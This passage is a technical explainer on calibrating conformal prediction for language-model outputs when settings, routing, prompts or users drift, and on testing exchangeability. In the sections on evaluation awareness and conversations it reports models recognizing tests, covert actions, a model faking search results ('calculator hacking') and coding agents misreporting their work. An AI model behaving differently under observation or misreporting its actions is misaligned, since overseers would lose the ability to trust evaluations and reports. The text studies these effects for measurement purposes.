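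These averages weight every mismatch equally. Moving from temperature 2 to 0.5 is an unusually large change, and the averages are of little use for estimating the effect of moving from 0.7 to 0.8.

### Calibrating for more than one configuration

If the deployment settings are known and fixed, the analyst should calibrate with the same settings. An analyst with access to the logits can avoid recalibrating for temperature changes by always computing the score at one fixed temperature, whatever temperature the system uses to generate text. A change of precision still requires new calibration data because it alters the logits.

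If the system picks a configuration at random for each request, the analyst can pool calibration data from all the configurations in the same proportions. The configuration is then a hidden variable that doesn't depend on position in the sequence, so the scores are exchangeable. But the guarantee holds only on average over the mixture. In the main experiment, where deployment always used nf4 at temperature 0.5, pooled calibration covered only 68.6% of MMLU-Pro questions.

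The maximum-threshold method gives a guarantee for each configuration separately. It computes a threshold $\hat q_c$ for every configuration $c$ and uses the largest:

$$\hat q_{\max} = \max_c \hat q_c.$$

If calibration and test scores are exchangeable within each configuration, $\hat q_c$ gives at least 90% coverage in configuration $c$. Raising a threshold can only add answers to a set, so $\hat q_{\max}$ gives at least 90% coverage in every configuration on the list, and it can be used without identifying the current configuration.

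This protection covers only the configurations on the list. In the four-option example, the correct answer scores 0.983 at temperature 0.5 but 0.999 at temperature 0.3. A maximum taken over temperatures from 0.5 to 2 could therefore be too low for a system that later runs at 0.3.

Doula and Mühlhäuser also propose a latent-configuration method, which tries to infer the current settings from the model's probabilities. It works as follows:

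1. Use half of the calibration data to compute a 95% threshold for each configuration.
2. For each item in the other half, record how many answers each of the 12 thresholds would accept. Train a classifier to recognize the configuration from these 12 numbers, using only part of this half.
3. Use the remaining items to calibrate a conformal set of plausible configurations, which contains the true one with 95% probability.
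4. For a new question, apply the largest threshold among the plausible configurations. If the set of configurations is empty, use the largest threshold of all.

The correct answer can be lost in two ways. The true configuration may be missing from the plausible set, or its own threshold may reject the answer. Each has a probability of at most 5%, so

$$P(\text{correct answer in the set}) \ge 1 - 0.05 - 0.05 = 0.90.$$

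This guarantee also assumes that the configurations in use occur in the same proportions as in the data for the third step. It holds only on average over those configurations, whereas the maximum-threshold guarantee holds for each one.

The next table gives the average number of answers per set in the main experiment, again averaged over the eight models.

| Benchmark | Matched | Maximum threshold | Latent configuration |
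|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 7.1 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| DBpedia-14 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| MobileActions | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.25 |

Both methods restored coverage to about 90% or more in nearly every case, but the latent-configuration method produced larger sets in all 32 combinations of model and benchmark. With Qwen2.5 3B and 7B on MMLU-Pro, it returned almost every option. Splitting the error budget explains some of this, since thresholds are higher at the 95% level than at the 90% level.

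The comparison favors the maximum-threshold method, though. Low temperatures tend to produce the highest thresholds, so the maximum is often close to the matched threshold for a system deployed at temperature 0.5. At temperature 2, the maximum would be much more conservative than necessary. In the four-option example, no option scores above 0.825 at that temperature, so a threshold of 0.983 accepts all four. The latent-configuration method might detect the high temperature and use a lower threshold.

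### From answer options to free text

Doula and Mühlhäuser restricted the experiments to fixed lists of answers so that they could compare the same candidates across configurations. Their argument that different score distributions rule out exchangeability applies equally to free text. But the size and direction of the effect do not carry over to free text, because temperature enters the score differently there.

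When the score measures agreement between sampled responses, as in Pang and colleagues' method, temperature does not rescale the score directly. It changes which responses the model produces. Suppose that a model gives one of two unrelated answers, whose vectors are at right angles, and that the more common answer has probability 0.88 at temperature 0.5 and 0.62 at temperature 2. In a very large batch, a response has an atypicality score of about $1-\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the probability of its answer:

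| Temperature | Score of the common answer | Score of the rare answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

Calibrating on this prompt at temperature 0.5 with an 80% target gives a threshold of about 0.06. At temperature 2, even the common answer scores above that threshold, so the filter rejects every response. Calibrating at temperature 2 instead gives a threshold of 0.38, which at temperature 0.5 accepts the common answer and covers 88% of responses. The problem here comes from raising the temperature after calibration, whereas on MMLU-Pro it came from deploying at a low temperature.

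Changing the precision affects free text by changing each token's probability, and the multiple-choice results do not show how much this would change a score based on meaning. All eight models were also small and ran on the experimenters' own workstation. To measure how a changed setting affects a large hosted model, an analyst has to run the same prompts under both settings.

### Daily and weekly cycles

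A hosted model could behave differently at busy times even if nobody changes a setting. Tschisgale and Wulff (February 2026) reported such a pattern in GPT-4o in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*. They sent one dated snapshot of the model the same physics problem ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, at temperature 1. An interruption of about a day left them with 6,930 responses from 693 time points.

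The problem came from the German Physics Olympiad and listed four statements about batteries and bulbs, only one of which was correct. Each response received a quarter of a point for every statement it classified correctly. The mean score was 0.632, with a standard deviation of 0.260 between responses, and scores showed no significant upward or downward trend over the three months.

To look for cycles, Tschisgale and Wulff averaged the ten scores at each time point and filled the gap with the overall mean. They then used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into waves of different frequencies. Following Welch's method, they cut the series into overlapping stretches of about 22 days, computed the strength of each frequency in each stretch, and averaged the results. To judge which frequencies were stronger than chance would produce, they shuffled the series 1,000 times and used the 95th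 percentile of the shuffled results at each frequency as the threshold.

Six frequencies exceeded this limit, with periods of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. None had a period of 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff explain this as a daily rhythm that varies over the week, which in theory produces waves with periods of 21 and 28 hours instead of one at 24. They attribute 20.3% of the variance in the averages to the six waves. The combined waves moved the score by 0.139 from lowest to highest, about 14% of the scale.

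The evidence for these cycles is weaker than it looks. The analysis tested about 87 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, so four or five would be expected to exceed the limit by chance. Six or more would exceed it in roughly a quarter of series with no cycles.

The total variance is also about what random sampling would produce. The average of ten independent responses with a standard deviation of 0.26 has a variance of $0.26^2/10 \approx 0.0068$. The published strengths of the six waves, together with the 20.3% figure, imply a total variance of about 0.0069, so random sampling could account for almost all of it without any effect from the time of day. The 20.3% also appears to be too high by a factor of two, because it treats the variance of a wave of amplitude $A$ as $A^2$, when it is $A^2/2$.

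A real cycle of a few percentage points could still go undetected in these data, because the average of ten responses has a standard error of 0.08. The study covers one problem and one model, and it does not include a model on a private server, where other users' demand could not affect the responses. Tschisgale and Wulff acknowledge these limits and do not claim to have identified the cause.

Response quality could vary with the time of day even if no one intends it. Anthropic states in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a report on faults in its Claude models, that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. But one of the faults appeared only at certain batch sizes, and batch sizes usually depend on how many requests are arriving.

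Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading measurements evenly over at least one full week. This takes little extra effort and is sensible for calibration even if the cycles do not exist. If live requests are also spread evenly over the week, the calibration scores will represent them. The guarantee then holds only on average over the week, so coverage could still be lower for someone who works only at the busiest hours.

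### Updates behind an unchanged name

Replacing the model can have a much larger effect than any daily cycle. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They gave each version 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked whether each number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

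The June version of GPT-4 had largely stopped giving the step-by-step reasoning that the prompt asked for. Its average response shrank from 638 characters to four, and it called 98.7% of the numbers composite. This put its accuracy near 50% because half the numbers in the test set were prime. The drop did not necessarily mean that GPT-4 had lost the ability to test for primes. A threshold calibrated in March on length, agreement or accuracy would have had no guarantee in June.

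Chen and colleagues could compare the versions because OpenAI offered both as dated snapshots. Developers can avoid this kind of change by requesting a dated snapshot instead of a general model name, which the provider can point to a newer version. But a snapshot fixes only the trained model, so the surrounding software, hidden instructions and hardware can still change.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three such changes in the company's coding assistant, Claude Code, and two related products:

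- From 4 March to 7 April, the default reasoning effort was medium instead of high, which made responses faster but less capable.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software should have cleared old reasoning once when the user returned, but it went on clearing it at every turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive.
- From 16 to 20 April, the hidden instructions included strict limits on response length. Anthropic's usual tests had found no problem, but a broader set later included one evaluation with a 3% drop.

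An analyst who set the reasoning effort explicitly would have avoided the first change. A script that sends calibration prompts one after another would have been very unlikely to reproduce the second, because it never leaves a session idle for an hour. None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API, so calibration through the API would have missed them all, even with the same model and the same visible prompts.

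OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its own coding assistant, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports no single large fault that could explain a steady decline. OpenAI did find slightly worse results on some older hardware, which it removed. A bug in how the software restricts token choices also affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, sometimes making the model switch languages mid-sentence.

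The investigation also found a change in how people used Codex. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex has the model summarize it and continues from the summary. A growing share of sessions had been summarized this way, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each summary. A calibration set of short sessions would therefore have become less representative over time, even if the model hadn't changed.

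### Requests on the wrong server

Anthropic's 2025 report describes a routing fault that affected only some requests. On 5 August, the system began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse responses. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Anthropic fixed the routing logic on 4 September and finished deploying the fix on 18 September.

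Two other faults overlapped with this one. A configuration error that began on 25 August occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in answers to English questions. The other fault, which depended on batch size, could exclude the most probable token. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

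A rare fault can lower guaranteed average coverage only slightly. If misrouting is independent of the prompt, a threshold calibrated before the fault still accepts at least 90% of the responses from the right servers. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, overall coverage is at least $0.992 \times 0.9 \approx 89\%$. In the worst hour, with 16% misrouted, the lower bound falls to $0.84 \times 0.9 \approx 76\%$.

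Some users fared much worse than average because the routing was "sticky". Once the wrong server had answered one request in a conversation, it was likely to answer the follow-up requests too. About 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message misrouted. The average bound guarantees nothing for a user whose whole conversation stays on the wrong server.

Sticky routing also makes responses dependent, which can reduce coverage even if the share of misrouted requests never changes. Suppose that 10% of sessions go to a bad server and that every response from it has a higher score than any response from a good one. An analyst collects 19 calibration responses in one session and sets a 90% threshold, and the new response comes from a separate session. If both sessions use the same kind of server, coverage is 90%. If only the new session uses a bad server, coverage is zero,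 and if only the calibration session does, coverage is 100%. The overall coverage is

$$0.9\,(0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0) + 0.1\,(0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.828.$$

Every response in this example, including the new one, has the same 10% chance of coming from a bad server, so the distribution does not shift. Coverage falls because the calibration responses share a server with one another but not with the new response. As in the earlier example of two model versions behind one address, exchangeability would hold, and coverage would be 90%, if the system chose a server independently for each request or if the new response came from the calibration session.

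If a fault begins after calibration, there is a distribution shift as well as this dependence. All 19 calibration responses then come from a good server. Coverage is 90% in nine sessions out of ten and zero in the tenth, so it averages $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$.

An analyst can guard against the dependence by opening a new session for each calibration response. If the method needs a batch of responses to each prompt, they can open a new session for each batch and treat the session as part of the unit. The batches are then exchangeable as long as the system routes calibration and live sessions the same way.

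Starting new sessions does not help if the provider routes whole accounts to another model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page describes safety checks that reroute some requests away from GPT-5.3-Codex, and affected accounts can apply to regain access. At the time of writing, the checks applied to whole accounts, though OpenAI planned to move most of them to individual requests. An analyst who calibrates on security questions could trigger such a check and collect every later response from a different model than ordinary users get. When checks apply to individual requests, the choice of model depends on the prompt, which does not break exchangeability if the same rule applies to calibration and live prompts. The Codex software had begun to notify users of rerouted requests, so an analyst could record which calibration responses came from another model.

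## When deployment prompts differ from calibration prompts

Even if the provider keeps the model and its settings fixed, the prompts will change. An analyst usually calibrates on a benchmark or on last month's logs, and the system then answers whatever people send next. The new prompts may have a different distribution, for instance because users start asking harder questions. They may also depend on one another, which can break the guarantee even if the overall mix of prompts stays the same.

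### A new mix of topics

Suppose that a threshold has a miscoverage rate (one minus coverage) of 5% on easy prompts and 55% on hard ones. If 10% of prompts are hard, the average is

$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.55 = 0.10,$$

so the threshold meets a 90% target. If the share of hard prompts later grows to 40%, the average becomes

$$0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.55 = 0.25.$$

The model is the same, and so are both rates. Every ten extra percentage points of hard prompts add five points of miscoverage.

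Only the distribution of prompts has to change here, since the prompts can still be independent of one another. Separate thresholds for easy and hard prompts would keep coverage at 90% for any mix of the two, but often nobody can tell that a prompt was hard until someone has checked the answer.

Two studies show how large the effect can be when the subject changes completely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, calibrated on questions from one subject and tested on questions from another, using Llama 3.1 8B and up to 500 MMLU-Pro questions from each of 14 subjects. They scored each answer as one minus its share of the model's sampled responses. They allowed an error rate of 28% because, in the worst subject, the correct answer was missing from the samples for about 27% of questions, and no threshold can include an answer the model never produced.

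With psychology as the calibration subject, miscoverage was usually above 28% on the 13 other subjects and reached 83% on mathematics. When the calibration subject was psychology or biology, many of the answer sets in other subjects were empty.

Wang and colleagues set the same-subject entries in the published grid to 28% by hand, so the grid has no measured baseline. In a separate test with a different score and a tolerated miscoverage rate of 30%, the same model had miscoverage of 29.2% within health and 30.0% within economics. The change of subject is therefore the likely cause of the failures.

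Wang and colleagues also report violations within a single subject, but these look like chance. For example, Qwen2 7B's miscoverage on health questions averaged 10.19% over 100 random splits, against a target of 10%. The standard deviation across splits was 2.85 points, so the standard error of the average is about 0.29 points, which is larger than the 0.19-point excess. Because the splits were random, a failure of exchangeability is also ruled out as the cause.

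Lin, Li and colleagues (2026, first posted October 2025) ran a broader version of the test in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*. They calibrated on each of 17 subjects from MMLU, an older exam benchmark, and tested on each of the others, which gives $17 \times 16 = 272$ ordered pairs for each of 16 open models. The target coverage was 90%. Every model had pairs with coverage well below that, and for several models the median pair was below it too.

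The pairs with low coverage are stronger evidence than the median. With nearly 600 questions per subject on average, chance alone would give a pair's coverage a standard deviation of only about 1.7 points. The median is less informative because each pair of subjects appears twice, with each subject used once for calibration and once for testing. A threshold that is too strict in one direction is often too loose in the other, so the median can stay near 90% even if the shifts are severe.

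Lin and colleagues also prove a bound which depends on how a shift changes the scores, rather than on how different the prompts look. If questions about tax replace questions about cooking and the scores are distributed as before, coverage does not suffer. (The remedy they propose is to reweight the calibration questions.)

Both studies simulate a shift by swapping one entire benchmark subject for another. Real traffic rarely changes from all psychology to all mathematics, so the 83% figure is better read as an extreme case than as a forecast.

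### Measurements on real traffic

The best evidence on real traffic comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026), which analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models. A grader model estimated how often responses fell into each of 20 categories of misbehavior, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. In the median category, the rate varied more within a single deployment than between one model and its successor. This doesn't prove that users' prompts caused the variation, because OpenAI also updated the models' hidden instructions during the deployments.

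In a second comparison, Williams and colleagues changed only the conversations. They had GPT-5.4 write the next response in conversations from the GPT-5.2 deployment and in conversations from its own, using the same software both times. The rate of misbehavior differed by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category. If a 10% miscoverage rate grew by the same factor, it would reach 25%, as in the example above, but miscoverage need not change in the same way as rates of rare misbehavior. The older conversations also contained earlier responses by a different model, so the factor reflects more than a change in what people ask.

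Predictions are less accurate when the prompts are several years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, to predict misbehavior rates for five recent OpenAI models. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production conversations.

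WildChat did worst on six categories connected with agents (systems in which a model uses tools over many steps), where Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than in the other categories. But they also report an average error of 3.6 for the eight misalignment categories, which include these six, and the two figures can't come from the same kind of average. A few extreme errors probably dominate the 37-fold figure. The poor results on agentic categories are still unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user turns.

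### Conversations and users as batches

One user's requests tend to resemble one another in topic and difficulty, so they are dependent even if the population of users never changes. A single user can also change the distribution of prompts. Suppose that half of the requests in a log come from one company's automated script, which sends only easy prompts, and that 20% of everyone else's prompts are hard. Then 10% of all prompts in the log are hard, and miscoverage is 10%. If the company cancels its subscription, the share of hard prompts doubles to 20% and miscoverage rises to 15%.

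Conversations also combine dependence with a change of distribution. The model's first response becomes part of the second prompt, and follow-up questions differ from opening ones. *SConU* and the MMLU study don't capture this because each of their questions stands alone. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) gives a sense of how long one response's effect can last. In sessions where a coding agent had misreported its work, 40.3% of sampled user messages expressed dissatisfaction, versus 17.9% in a comparison sample. Excluding the messages in which users first challenged the report, the share was still 30.7%.

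A whole conversation can still serve as the response batch. If conversations come from a common source and none affects another, the rank argument applies to any single number computed from each, such as its worst score. A threshold for single responses is harder to justify, because turns in their original order are not exchangeable. Shuffling the turns makes them exchangeable, but the guarantee then applies to a randomly chosen turn, not to a specific one such as the tenth.

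It also counts every conversation equally, however long it is. Suppose that nine conversations in ten have a single response, with 5% miscoverage, while the tenth has 20 responses, with 55% miscoverage. The average over conversations is 10%. Over all responses it is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 1 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 20 \times 0.55}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 20} \approx 0.39.$$

An analyst who promises that 90% of responses will pass needs to know which of these averages the promise refers to.

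Stored memory carries information from one conversation to the next, so a user's conversations are no longer separate units, and the user's whole history must be treated as one batch. Memory also changes the distribution of prompts. The model receives a different prompt for an account with six months of stored notes than for a new account, and calibrating only on new accounts would miss that difference.

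Session labels in a log may not match the real units of work either. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026), which analyzes a creative assistant, found that when a user left the chat and then exported work begun there, the software logged the export under a different session. An analyst who relied on the labels would have treated one piece of work as two separate sessions.

Treating users as batches works only if the users are exchangeable, and they aren't if they influence one another over time. For example, a prompt template might spread through a company, with each employee copying it from the last and changing it a little. Employees who are close together in the chain would send more similar prompts than those far apart, so reordering them would change the joint probability. If everyone had received the same template before calibration began, it would be a shared hidden variable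 and would not break exchangeability. Treating each company as one batch may solve the problem, but leaves far fewer batches.

Later users may also be different people from the early adopters. If 10% of early adopters' prompts are hard and 40% of the general public's are, miscoverage can rise from 10% to 25% when the public starts using the model, even if every user acts independently. Grouping responses by user accounts for dependence among each user's responses but does not correct for this change in the mix of prompts.

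### Retries and agents

When a response is poor, the user often tries again, so the response affects which prompts come next. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, found that users took active steps in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. The most common were repairs, such as correcting the model or adding evidence (49.7%), and reformulating the prompt (22.3%). Some users retry without saying what was wrong. In an example from *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a user asks for 20 more ideas and wants them to be creative, then asks for another 20 without commenting on the first batch.

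Some retries refine a response rather than correct a failure. In the creative assistant, 44.4% of chat users reformulated their requests, compared with 33.1% of those who searched a gallery, but the chat users were mostly adjusting an image or design they had just seen. Other users give up instead of retrying. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) lists expressed frustration among the strongest negative predictors of continued ChatGPT use. Retries add prompts of the kind the model handles badly, and departures remove them, so the share of such prompts could rise or fall.

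An agent's output becomes part of its next prompt. If it misreads a file in the first step, every later prompt in the run may contain the mistake. The steps are dependent, and their distribution changes as the context fills up, so the run is the natural unit to treat as exchangeable. Even runs are dependent if they share a code repository, because one run can edit files that the next one reads.

### How a filter changes its own traffic

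A filter can raise its own rejection rate through retries alone. Return to the case with 10% hard prompts, where the filter rejects 5% of responses to easy prompts and 55% of responses to hard ones. Suppose that users whose response is rejected resend the prompt until one gets through, and that the attempts are independent. An easy prompt takes $1/0.95 \approx 1.05$ attempts on average, and a hard one takes $1/0.45 \approx 2.22$. The share of hard prompts among all requests is then

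$$\frac{0.1 \times 2.22}{0.1 \times 2.22 + 0.9 \times 1.05} \approx 0.19,$$

and the filter rejects $0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.19 \approx 14.5\%$ of responses instead of 10%. Users are asking the same questions as before. If the analyst calibrated on traffic from before the filter existed, the guarantee still holds for first attempts but not for the requests that the server actually receives.

Retries matter more when the filter is meant to stop harmful responses. A guarantee for single responses does not cover repeated attempts. If the filter catches 90% of harmful responses and a user regenerates ten times, at least one gets through with probability $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$.

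The filter also affects the data available for recalibration. Suppose an analyst recalibrates every week at a 90% target, using only the responses that reached users. The old threshold has already removed the highest tenth of the scores, so the new one removes the highest tenth of what is left. The share of raw responses that the filter accepts falls from 90% to 81% after one recalibration and to about 59% after four, even if the prompts never change. To avoid this, the analyst has to keep the rejected responses in the calibration data.

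Users may also deliberately adapt their prompts to a filter. Suppose a filter blocks responses with a risk score above 0.9, and some users find wordings that produce the same harmful content with a score of 0.85. More responses then pass, so coverage may look better even though the filter misses more harmful content. The prompts now depend on the threshold, which the analyst computed from the calibration set, so the new responses are not exchangeable with the calibration responses even if the topics are the same. New calibration data would represent these users' prompts only until they adapted again.

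### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, then recognizable test prompts are not exchangeable with real ones, even if they match in topic and difficulty.

There is good evidence that models can tell tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. It measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript ranks as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activations of six models instead of asking them.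 In all six, a simple classifier trained on those activations separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7.

Williams and colleagues found a much sharper contrast between traditional evaluations and OpenAI's own traffic. A detector based on GPT-5.2 labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. Many of its false alarms in production involved school assignments or users informally testing the model.

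Suppose, for example, that a model classifies 99% of test prompts and 5% of real prompts as tests, and that its scores exceed the threshold on 10% of the prompts it classifies as tests and 30% of the others. Miscoverage is then about 10% on the test prompts and 29% in deployment. The classification rates are close to the detector's, but the 10% and 30% are invented, and the evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test is mixed.

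OpenAI stated in March 2026 that models' awareness of being evaluated had already affected the results of some alignment evaluations. Separately, OpenAI reduced covert actions by its o3 model from 13% to 0.4% in a set of tests, but warned that models' growing ability to recognize tests may have confounded the result. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models that said they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would, and another in which recognizing a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues from eight experiments with 37 open models that safety claims should specify which aspect of awareness they measure.

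A high detection score therefore does not show that a calibration set is unusable. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on how often models would recognize a test unprompted, because their prompts ask outright whether a transcript is a test. They did not test whether models act on the answer. Their real transcripts came from public sources that probably do not match any provider's traffic. The style of the model that wrote a transcript also accounted for 11.25% of the variance in how test-like the real transcripts seemed.

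Replaying production conversations avoids most of the cues. Williams and colleagues cut real conversations off after a user's message and had the candidate model write the next response. The detector labeled 5.12% of these replays as tests, almost the same share as for live traffic. Explicit reasoning about being in an alignment test appeared in 0.007% of replays and 0.018% of production conversations, compared with 26.8% of transcripts from tests for scheming.

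A replay can still differ from deployment in ways other than its prompts. The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the replay software and the production system, not to the prompts.

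Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' replies for OpenAI employees' coding tasks. When the simulator had the original run, a copy of the code from that time, and other records, a model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

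The ChatGPT replays covered only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data, and left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attachments. Each replay also ended after one response, so it could not show how users would react to the new model. However, preliminary trials with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

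## Testing whether responses are exchangeable

An analyst who has stored responses in the order they arrived can test whether that order carries information. If the responses are exchangeable, every order is equally likely, so a statistic that depends on order should not be extreme compared with its values under random shuffles. If a script shuffles the responses before saving them, they become exchangeable even if the system changed halfway through, and the test can't detect the change.

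### Shuffle batches, not single responses

In the earlier source, half the prompts succeed 90% of the time and half succeed 10% of the time. Suppose the source stays the same from week to week, and each week an analyst draws ten new prompts from it, collects ten responses to each, and compares the week's success rate with the previous week's.

If the analyst shuffles the 200 responses individually, the difference between the two shuffled groups has a standard deviation of about 0.07, and a 5% test rejects whenever the weeks differ by more than about 0.14. But the actual difference between the weeks has a standard deviation of 0.18, because one week can draw more hard prompts than the other by chance, so the test gives a false positive about 45% of the time.

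Shuffling whole batches of responses fixes this. If the batches are exchangeable, each of the 184,756 ways to pick ten batches out of 20 was equally likely to be this week's group, so false alarms occur at most 5% of the time. However, the test has lower power, meaning it is less likely to detect a real change. In this design, the success rate would have to fall by roughly 0.36 for the test to detect the drop even half the time.

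Sending the same ten prompts in both weeks gives the test much more power. If the system has not changed and the calls are independent, the responses to any one prompt are exchangeable across the two weeks, so the analyst can shuffle the week labels within each prompt. Differences in difficulty between prompts then cancel, and the test catches a fall of 0.12 about 80% of the time. However, it can only detect a change in the system, so the analyst has to compare batches from real traffic to find out whether users have started sending different prompts.

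### Early against late, and trends

The simplest test compares the average score of the early batches with that of the late ones. To look for a steady trend, the analyst can instead multiply each batch's average score by its position in the sequence, add up the products, and check how often a random reordering of the batches gives a total at least as large. If the average scores of five batches rise at every step, only the observed order, out of 120 possible orders, gives a total that large, so the p-value is $1/120$.

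Both tests can miss a score that rises and then falls back. A better statistic for slow cycles measures whether neighbouring batches are more alike than distant ones. Bartels's ratio test, which uses the differences between successive ranks, is a standard choice. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, applied it to 9,298 scanned handwritten digits in their original order and got a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-11}$. The analyst must choose the statistic before looking at the data, because running three tests and reporting the smallest p-value can raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to almost 15%.

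An item's score may depend on the other items in the data, as Pang and colleagues' agreement score does. Vovk proves that any valid test of exchangeability for numbers remains valid for such scores, as long as reordering the items reorders the scores in the same way. Tests of the stronger i.i.d. assumption may not remain valid. Suppose each item in an even-sized set scores 1 if it lies above the median of the others and 0 otherwise. Exactly half the scores are then 1, which would rarely happen in a large set of i.i.d. scores, so a test can reject the i.i.d. assumption for the scores even though the items are i.i.d.

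### Comparing the text itself

A test on one score misses any change in the responses that doesn't affect that score. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the responses directly to check whether a company that sells access to an open model is serving that model. The same test can compare a service's current output with its past output.

The test uses a distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel $k$, a function that measures how similar two responses to the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues' preferred kernel counts the positions at which the two responses have the same token. If $y$ and $y'$ are independent responses from the reference model and $z$ and $z'$ are independent responses from the service, the distance for that prompt is

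$$\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)].$$

Suppose a response is a single token, either "yes" or "no", and that the reference model outputs "yes" 80% of the time and the service does so 50% of the time. Two reference responses match with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, two service responses match with probability 0.5, and a reference response matches a service response with probability 0.5. The distance is $0.68 + 0.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.18$. It would be zero if the two distributions were the same.

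The permutation version of the test has three steps:

1. Collect equally many responses from the reference and the service, drawing a prompt at random from a fixed set for each response.
2. Estimate the distance from the two samples.
3. Repeatedly shuffle the responses, with their prompts, between the two samples, and count how often the distance is at least as large as the observed one.

Shuffling single responses is correct here because a prompt is drawn separately at random for each response, and the test concerns only the prompts in the set.

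Gao and colleagues measured the power of the test on five models, using 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia. The altered versions either stored the weights at lower precision or added a hidden watermark to the text. With an average of ten responses per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, median power was 77.4%. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

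They then audited 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, all offering Llama models. Eleven gave responses that differed in distribution from those of Meta's published weights, at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The result is two years old, but it shows that a shared model name did not guarantee a shared distribution.

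### Low power and misleading alarms

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found the test much weaker. On smaller models, its power to detect 8-bit weights stayed below 20%. On larger models, it did no better than chance when the 8-bit version handled a fifth of the requests. They also argue that different serving software can produce large distances between copies of the same model, which leads to false results.

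That second objection matters more to someone checking a provider's honesty than to someone checking exchangeability. If the new software changes the distribution of responses, the new responses are not exchangeable with the old ones, even if the weights are the same. But requiring exact matches would be too strict. Cai and colleagues compared several services with their own copies of two models on 100 prompts, always taking the most probable token, and the outputs never matched exactly.

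Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use the rank argument instead. For each of 100 prompts, they take one response from the service and 100 from a local copy of the model. They score each response by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' positions in the local model's list of tokens, ordered from most to least likely. They then rank the service's response among the local ones, breaking ties at random. If the two models are the same, the rank as a share of the total is close to uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This holds for easy and hard prompts alike, so ranks from different prompts can be pooled in a single test of uniformity.

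The next table compares how well the two methods detect when a provider secretly substitutes a version with compressed weights. It gives the average power as the substitute's share of requests goes from zero to 100%, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
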